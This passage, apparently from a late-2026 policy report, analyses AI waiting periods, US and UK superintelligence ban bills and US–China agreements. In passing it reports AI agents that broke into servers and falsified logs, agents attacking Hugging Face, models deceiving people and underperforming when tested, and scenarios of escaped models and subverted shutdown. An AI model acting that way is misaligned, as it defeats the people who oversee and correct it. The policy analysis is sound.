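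The claim that America would keep its lead over China is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better security for weights and algorithms, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these measures slow China by as much as pacing slows the United States, the lead stays the same. But they work gradually and some can be evaded, while a waiting period would delay American companies from the first day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. That seems right for a delay of a few months, but it can't be right for the many years Lifland wants. Lifland accepts that such a slowdown would probably need an agreement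 with China.

### What a three-month wait would achieve

If a new generation of models arrives every four months, developers produce six in two years. Adding a full three-month wait to each would lengthen the interval to seven months and reduce the two-year total to about three and a half.

The true effect would be smaller because research does not stop during the wait. Engineers keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which may be nearly as good as the new one. If they work at a fraction *s* of the speed the new model would allow, they complete *sW* months' worth of work during a wait of *W* months. If a generation would otherwise take *G* months, the interval between generations becomes *G* + (1 − *s*)*W*, provided the next model isn't finished before the wait ends.

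| Research speed with the older model | Interval between generations | Generations in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (research stops) | 7 months | 3.4 |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4.6 months | 5.2 |
| 90% | 4.3 months | 5.6 |

If the old model does research 80% as fast as the new one, waiting three months to use the new model for research delays each generation by less than three weeks. The wait has more effect when the new model is a much better researcher than the old one, the situation Amodei fears. He compares the rule to a control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

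The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives estimates of similar size. Lifland uses it to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low.

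*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) puts a 60-day wait into the same forecasting model and finds a four-month delay to superintelligence, about a third of the shorter of the two periods Amodei hopes for. The two studies agree, but an error in the shared model would affect both. Lifland also stresses that his medians come from wide distributions, and his estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement.

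### Deciding which models have to wait

A law based on "significantly greater capabilities" needs a way to measure them. Training compute is the easiest thing to count, but it becomes a poor guide as algorithms improve. Benchmark scores measure capabilities more directly, but developers choose how to run the tests, models may perform below their ability, and a test can no longer distinguish new models once they all get nearly full marks. The most direct measure would be how much faster a company's researchers work with the new model, but only the company can easily collect that evidence, and it would have a reason to find a small effect.

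Any threshold also gives developers a reason to advance in small steps. If a model has to wait when it is 50% better than its predecessor on some agreed scale, four successive improvements of 11% each would compound to more than 50% without triggering the rule. A law could prevent this by requiring that each model be compared with the last one that completed a wait.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, would impose a waiting period based on training compute rather than capability. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the wait would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would run from the last change to the model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but not for frontier research. This is much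 easier to apply than a test of capability. But a developer who retrained a model to fix a dangerous flaw would have to restart the wait, which gives developers a reason to put off such fixes.

The bill would also cap the share of a company's compute that goes into frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The cap would slow research immediately, whether people or AI are doing it, and the company could still earn money by using its remaining chips for customers. The wait would matter more once AI does most of the research. Both would start on 1 April 2027 for developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage for the cap or the number of days for the wait, so it isn't clear how strict they would be. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the rate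 of progress or set a minimum amount of compute for safety work.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they found serious loopholes in it. The bill exempts models below 10²⁵ operations, so a company could do its research with smaller models, and algorithms may already have improved enough for a new small model to beat an older large one. A developer could also leave research to start-ups that use its models without any wait, then benefit from the results. Independent checks on how companies divide their compute would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Even without the exemption, they worry that the bill would slow development too little and too late, and they call a delay of about a year "quite optimistic".

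### A statute or an agreement between companies

A federal statute would bind every developer in the country. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed, so they would need enough Republican votes to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. Amodei wants any federal law to let states be stricter in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from liability. Letting states be stricter would help SB 27 survive if it and a federal law both passed.

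Companies could act sooner by agreeing among themselves, but antitrust law is an obstacle. It exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to delay better products looks like that kind of agreement. Subscribers could argue that they are paying for worse models than competition would have given them. A lawsuit in September already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of coordinating to slow development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

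Good motives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court did not accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Pacing AI development differs because the danger may come from the race itself, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that distinction.

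AI companies have therefore asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while also asking for permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). On the left, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

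Antitrust experts mostly think an exemption is unnecessary. In a small survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), virtually none wanted Congress to write one, though many would welcome official guidance. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

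That is probably true of sharing test results or setting security standards, but it is much less clear for an agreement to slow development. A business review letter also doesn't stop customers from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect such an agreement, but only if the president approved it, and his administration has shown no sympathy for the idea. A statute avoids the problem because each company would be obeying the law, without having to agree on anything with its rivals.

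### Too much or too little

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) likewise asks who would benefit most from the rules. Anthropic clearly has an interest in them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf also wants regulation, but doesn't want the industry to set its own pace.

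A waiting period could protect the leading companies or weaken them, depending on how the law defines a stronger model. If "stronger" means better than the best model in the industry, only the leaders have to wait, and their rivals catch up. If it means better than the same company's previous model, every company has to wait, and the current ranking is more likely to last. Sacks's objection therefore applies much more to the second definition. The first would weaken Anthropic's position, so a legislator who suspects the company's motives could draft the law that way and see whether Anthropic still supports it.

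The other complaint is that Anthropic has offered very little. METR's estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed came out less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, and ABC News (2026) put the contrast in its headline, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from the danger point. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and only if research stopped completely during each one.

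Others want an immediate pause. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

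If Christiano's forecast is right, a waiting period that adds four months is far too weak, though still better than nothing. If AI still contributes little to the research, the wait would slow development only slightly and have few downsides. It is therefore a reasonable measure to adopt under uncertainty. A legislature could start with a 60-day wait, close the gaps that critics found in SB 27, and let an agency lengthen the wait if evaluators found that each new model was speeding up development of the next. The agency would need that power from the beginning, because by the time the evidence was clear, there might be only a month between generations of models.

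## Laws that would ban superintelligence

A waiting period slows AI development but still lets developers build stronger models eventually. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills that would permanently ban the most powerful kind, superintelligence. Both bills would also restrict work that leads towards it, so they would affect many systems that are far less powerful.

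### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the American bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence.

Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would also pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says this means systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

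After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

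Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

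The rule for ending the pause is a weak point. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who opposed the pause could end it early by declaring a small staff sufficient and issuing permissive rules. A fixed deadline for the first rules, with a vote in Congress on any extension, would make both harder.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who proposed the kill-switch amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group calls it a first step towards an international agreement.

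Under ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a person who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also order the model's weights, code and hardware to be destroyed, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

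Much of the draft concerns what it calls precursors. Compute suppliers chosen by the Home Secretary would have to record who their customers are and how much compute they use. Developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology.

Automating AI research would be a separate crime, also with a maximum sentence of life in prison. The offence would cover research in which AI systems influence the aims or methods and no person has approved those aims and methods before each major stage. This is far stricter than Amodei's waiting period, and it could affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

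The draft would also make some defensive security work legally risky. Deliberately making a model materially better at breaking into computers would count as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions would be no defence. A British security company that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' systems could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill. A licence for such work would fix this without weakening the ban much.

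*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to back the bill but said it was "exploring" targeted action. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

### What the definitions cover

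Campaigners define superintelligence broadly. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Sanders calls it a mind that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control. A criminal law needs a more exact definition, because engineers have to know in advance whether their work is legal.

According to its summary, the American bill would ban any AI system that meets either of two definitions. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The British draft covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the government, armed forces,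 intelligence services or police.

| Definition | Present frontier models | Narrow superhuman system | Model that is dangerous only after modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, human-level performance | Arguably illegal | Legal | Illegal if the change is easy |
| US, disempowerment | Probably legal | Illegal only if it could carry out a takeover | Legal until someone modifies it |
| UK draft, defeating state authorities | Uncertain | Illegal if it could seriously damage national security | Legal until someone modifies it, but its developer might be guilty of recklessness |

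Present models could already meet the first American definition. Walker (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The text introduced three weeks later is narrower. As Stan describes it, a system has to beat humans, not just match them, in most domains or tasks.

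This still leaves open which humans and which tasks count. Suppose the new department tested a model on 100 tasks, and the model beat the average adult on 80 of them but the best specialists on only 30. The model would be illegal if the law meant average adults, but legal if it meant the best specialists. The department could also change the result by adding tasks that AI does badly. A court would probably reject a reading that outlawed every leading model, since that would make the pause on advanced AI nearly redundant, but an engineer who relied on this would still risk 20 years in prison.

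The disempowerment definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly, because no safe experiment shows whether a system could overthrow a government. The July agents broke into a company's servers and falsified logs, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. "Undermining" a government is a much easier standard to meet. AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). A prosecutor could call that undermining, though the defence could reply that the word only illustrates the disempowerment of humanity and does not add a separate offence.

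None of the three definitions covers a chess program, which is superhuman at chess but harmless. A system that can only hack would not meet the American test of broad ability, but it could meet the British definition if it could disable police or military networks. The British offences also apply to the state, so a cyberweapon that the armed forces built for use against an enemy might be illegal if it could do the same damage in Britain.

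Modification causes the most trouble for models whose weights are public. A model that can be "easily" modified might take a hobbyist an afternoon to modify, or a well-funded laboratory a month. A new technique could make an old model easy to upgrade, so a developer who obeyed the law at release could be breaking it a year later without having done anything. Legislators could avoid this by requiring that models be judged at release, using the best modification methods known at the time and a stated budget, such as 1% of the compute used to train the model.

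### The argument for a ban

ControlAI argues that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that building it anywhere could cause human extinction. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning. The argument also depends on governments being able to enforce a ban while only a few companies can build superintelligence.

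"No method exists" could mean that nobody has found one or that nobody ever could. The incidents of 2026 support the first reading, since developers failed to contain agents far weaker than superintelligence. The second reading is much harder to establish. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that people still debate whether superintelligence is possible and, if so, whether it would be impossible to control.

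Those who see control as an engineering problem expect it to improve as aviation safety did, with engineers learning from each accident how to prevent the next. Supporters of a ban reply that this works only if people survive the accidents. In a PoliticsHome article, Sobel adds that superintelligent systems would be smarter and more capable than the safety engineers and security agencies trying to contain them. That is a good reason to stop while the control problem is unsolved, but justifying a permanent ban requires the stronger claim that nobody will ever solve it.

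Supporters also put the burden of proof on developers, because a mistake could be irreversible. However, a ban would delay the good that a safe superintelligence might do. If, for illustration, superintelligence could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a ten-year ban would result in 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the ban would save more lives on average than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the ban would have to cut the chance by more than 3.75 points. These estimates leave out future generations, and including them would make extinction look far worse.

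Supporters answer the worry about lost benefits by saying that ordinary AI would remain legal. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This answer is reasonable for the ban itself but less so for the pause, which would delay any new model above 10²⁵ operations, including one for medical research.

The practical premise is the most doubtful, because a law in one country could move development abroad. The British draft does not punish work done entirely outside the United Kingdom. An American ban would cover most of the leading companies, but Chinese developers could overtake them soon after they stopped.

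Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks self-interest could solve the enforcement problem. He argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne, 2026). If leaders believed that, they would have no reason to race. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which assumes that the winner will be able to control it. The disagreement over enforcement is therefore partly about whether superintelligence can be controlled, and a government that wants others to join a ban first has to persuade them that it cannot be.

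Development could also continue in secret, though for now a frontier training run needs too many chips and people to hide easily. The British draft would give whistleblowers immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. If each of 300 employees on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be about 5%. With only ten employees, it would be about 90%, so this protection would weaken as AI took over more of the research and projects needed fewer people.

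### What a ban would need in order to work

Inspectors would have to examine AI systems before they were finished. The British draft lets them enter business premises, demand records and operate any AI system themselves. They could also stop the developer from watching or recording their tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The government could order a company to stop an activity, and in an emergency could do so even if the company had broken no law. An emergency order would last up to six months, and ministers would have to give Parliament reasons for any renewal.

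The law would also need to set a clear limit well below superintelligence, because a developer who discovers a violation after training has already created the danger. A compute threshold covers fewer dangerous systems as algorithms improve, so the limit would have to rest partly on tests of particular abilities. Legislators would have to choose abilities that distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones.

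The American bill's list of warning signs is poorly drawn. It includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Models have already deceived people in experiments, so a ban on every system that can do so might leave no frontier model legal. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Under the second approach, which is much more workable, the department would measure how well a model can do each of these things and stop development at a set level.

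Severe penalties could discourage a company from admitting that it had built a superintelligence by accident. The British draft would require ministers to create, within six months, a self-reporting scheme for developers who had taken the prescribed precautions. An American law with 20-year sentences needs a similar scheme, since officials would want to know about such an accident at once.

The American proposal would ban superintelligence permanently, and the British draft has no clause for lifting its ban. Both define superintelligence mostly by what a system can do, so a system could be illegal even if its developer controlled it perfectly. Under the British draft, a court judging recklessness would ignore precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed. If researchers solved the control problem, legislators would have to pass a new law before anyone could use the solution.

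A better law would specify what evidence could end the ban. For example, developers might have to predict how each of several models allowed under the ban would behave, and independent testers would try to prove the predictions wrong. If the predictions repeatedly held up, an expert board could recommend a single monitored project, and the legislature would vote on whether to allow it. Some risk would remain, because evidence from weaker systems might not hold for a superintelligent one. But without such a procedure, developers would have less reason to fund research on control, and opponents could fairly object that no evidence could ever end the ban.

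### Support in Congress, Parliament and the public

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the American bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities. But it comes from the Democrats' progressive wing, and Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

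It has support from some staff at the companies it would restrict, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi on AI, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach".

In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter on 11 September asking Prime Minister Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). ControlAI counts more than 125 British lawmakers, out of well over 1,000 in the two houses, and more than 30 Canadian ones as supporters of its wider campaign. The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake secured a debate for 19 November, the first in the Commons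 chamber on regulating advanced AI.

The British government accepts much of Sobel's account of the problem and differs from him mainly over how to respond. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. As AI minister, Narayan had also said in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

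Public worry about AI is easier to measure than support for a ban. In an AP-NORC poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year earlier. Someone who worries about a data centre's water use may have no view on superintelligence. Answers to a direct question about a ban would depend heavily on how superintelligence was defined. Many people would probably want to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that operates "beyond our control", as Sanders puts it. Fewer might want to ban software that does most office work better than the average employee, though the first definition in his bill could cover that too.

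## Agreements between states and how compliance would be checked

A national ban leaves developers abroad free to continue, and an AI system that escaped from their servers could spread to almost any country. Many proposals for preventing loss of control therefore call for an international agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives two more reasons for one: checking compliance requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety.

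A state that pauses AI development alone gains little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The six-month estimate may now be too high. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on the market.

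### When checking would be enough

Whether an agreement could last depends partly on what each state expects to gain by winning the race. Suppose a state gives a score of 3 to both sides holding back, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If it believes that nobody can control superintelligence, it might give racing alone a score of only 2, because its own system would endanger it too. If the rival complies with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections that raised the state's estimate of *p* from 30% to 80% would therefore make holding back the better choice.

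A state that expects to control the technology might give racing alone a score of 4. Racing is then worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from restraint, so trust in the rival isn't enough. The agreement also has to reduce the gain from cheating, either through penalties or by catching it early enough for the other side to respond. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that he would give racing alone the higher score.

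### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

The least ambitious option is a way for rivals to reach each other in an emergency. The United States and China have agreed to set one up, after a slow start. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls their first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years then passed without another official dialogue.

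Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

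*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical announcements. The main difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where China's State Council wrote "AI". In Washington the new term covers all AI, but almost everyone else uses it for systems far beyond human ability. Officials should agree on its meaning before they rely on the channel, because someone who took "SI incident" literally might not report an attack by ordinary AI agents.

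The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November but put less in writing than before. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives Trump's account and China's. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports a further claim by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that appeared in no written statement released after the talks.

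| Point | Who announced it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Matching written statements |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Matching written statements |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China, November | China's own account of the talks |
| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, November | Verbal, without details |
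| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent, November | Verbal |

The military point would be the most valuable if the two governments did agree on it, because it bears directly on passive loss of control. But either government could deny or reinterpret it at any time. Publishing the same sentence would take both governments little effort and would show whether they had agreed on anything.

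The incident channel is more solid, but the announcements do not specify who would answer, how quickly, or what counts as an incident. Suppose copies of an escaped American model were running on servers in Shanghai. A call would help only if it reached a Chinese official who could confirm the call was genuine and order the servers shut down that night. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that, in the wider talks, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

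In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But a political dispute can close a channel just when an accident becomes more dangerous. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. An AI channel might be more likely to stay open if it were run by technical staff and backed by a written promise to continue during disputes.

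### Shared principles

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

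Governments can sign principles quickly because principles leave much open. China already says AI should stay under human control, and so does Burnham, but "control" could mean that a person approves each action or only that someone can switch the system off. OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet the attack went on for days. Under the weaker meaning, a state could sign the compact in good faith without changing anything it does.

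The G20 also works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, and Trump is hostile to global control of AI. The clause on disclosure is probably the best place to press for detail. If members agreed on a common form for incident reports and a deadline for sending them, officials in one country could learn from a failure in another before it happened at home. Members could agree on the form and deadline without settling what human control means.

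### Red lines

A red line is a specific limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and backed by robust enforcement. It does not specify the lines, and choosing them is the difficult part. With only weeks left, governments have not agreed on any.

One possible rule is that no AI system may break into outside computers. The July attack would plainly have broken it, and the victim could have confirmed that. But governments use software to break into one another's networks and are unlikely to stop, so the rule would probably cover only break-ins that no person had ordered. A government caught spying could then blame a runaway AI system, and a government that really had a runaway system might not be believed. Investigators would need the system's logs to tell whether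 a person had ordered the break-in.

A ban on training any model that is able to escape would apply earlier than a ban based on observable conduct, before anyone suffered harm. However, it would rely on tests, and a model may perform below its ability if it recognises that it is being tested. A workable agreement might use both, so that conduct anyone can observe triggers an automatic pause and test results justify closer inspection.

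### A conditional treaty

A conditional treaty lets AI development continue as long as each powerful model passes an examination. Scholefield and colleagues proposed one in March 2025. Ideally, it would cover both companies and governments, and both civilian and military models. The United States and China would both have to join for it to be effective.

The treaty would regulate models above a compute threshold set by national AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't specify a number. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that people know little about how much compute makes a model dangerous.

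The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model several times during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the government of the developer's own country would have to make the developer pause.

The proposal requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. But Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has said tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. The institutes might never approve a model if they took the requirement literally. If they accepted weaker evidence, they would need to agree on how much weaker it could be, or each country would judge its own companies by its own standard.

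That risk is serious because an institute may be allowed to examine in depth only models from its own country. The United States and China would then each have to accept the verdict of the other's state body on the other's models. Teams with examiners from both countries would help, though both sides would worry about espionage.

The treaty also sets no penalty for a government that refuses to order a pause. Its designers think access to trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives. In one scheme they discuss, an international body would certify states that meet the standard, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This could bring in smaller countries, but it would do less to discipline the United States or China, whose markets are too large for most countries to give up.

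### A halt

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop development of stronger general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. It follows the wording of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and is much more detailed than the other proposal.

| Term | Conditional treaty | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Set by safety institutes | Prior approval from 10²² operations; ban above 10²⁴ |
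| Inspectors | Safety institutes and private auditors | US and Chinese inspectors, with an international technical body |
| What is forbidden | Continuing to develop a model with unacceptable risk | Training above the limit, research towards superintelligence, and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 top chips |
| Who may order a stop | Safety institutes decide; the government enforces | The technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
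| Violators | No penalty named | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, military attack |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and several existing models exceed it. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. For training between the two thresholds, a developer would have to use only techniques on an approved list, hand over its code for review and let reviewers see its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve the training in writing. The technical body could exempt safe activities such as medical technology.

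The 16-chip limit refers to Nvidia's H100, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten such clusters working together with perfect efficiency could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 73 days, so the draft also forbids linking small clusters to evade the limit and restricts research on training across many sites. Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities.

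The voting rule could defeat much of this, because the United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, or an order to pause its own training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against them. An AI agreement could similarly let an inspection or pause proceed unless both countries objected.

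Military action, by contrast, would not need the council's approval. A state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could sabotage it, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack met the agreement's conditions. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its territory. In a dispute between the two leading powers, the accused state could therefore veto the mild remedies but not military action, which is the most dangerous one.

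Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement, that it would give up the American lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that the present race is worse because it could concentrate even more power in the few people who control the first superintelligence. This reply is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. It is less persuasive to someone who expects slower progress, since the surveillance would begin immediately.

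Other countries would also have to accept that American or Chinese inspectors could refuse their training runs. The draft's main incentive to join is that only members may own AI chips in large numbers. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so it would need a special arrangement. The draft cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a separate agreement.

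### What each side could check

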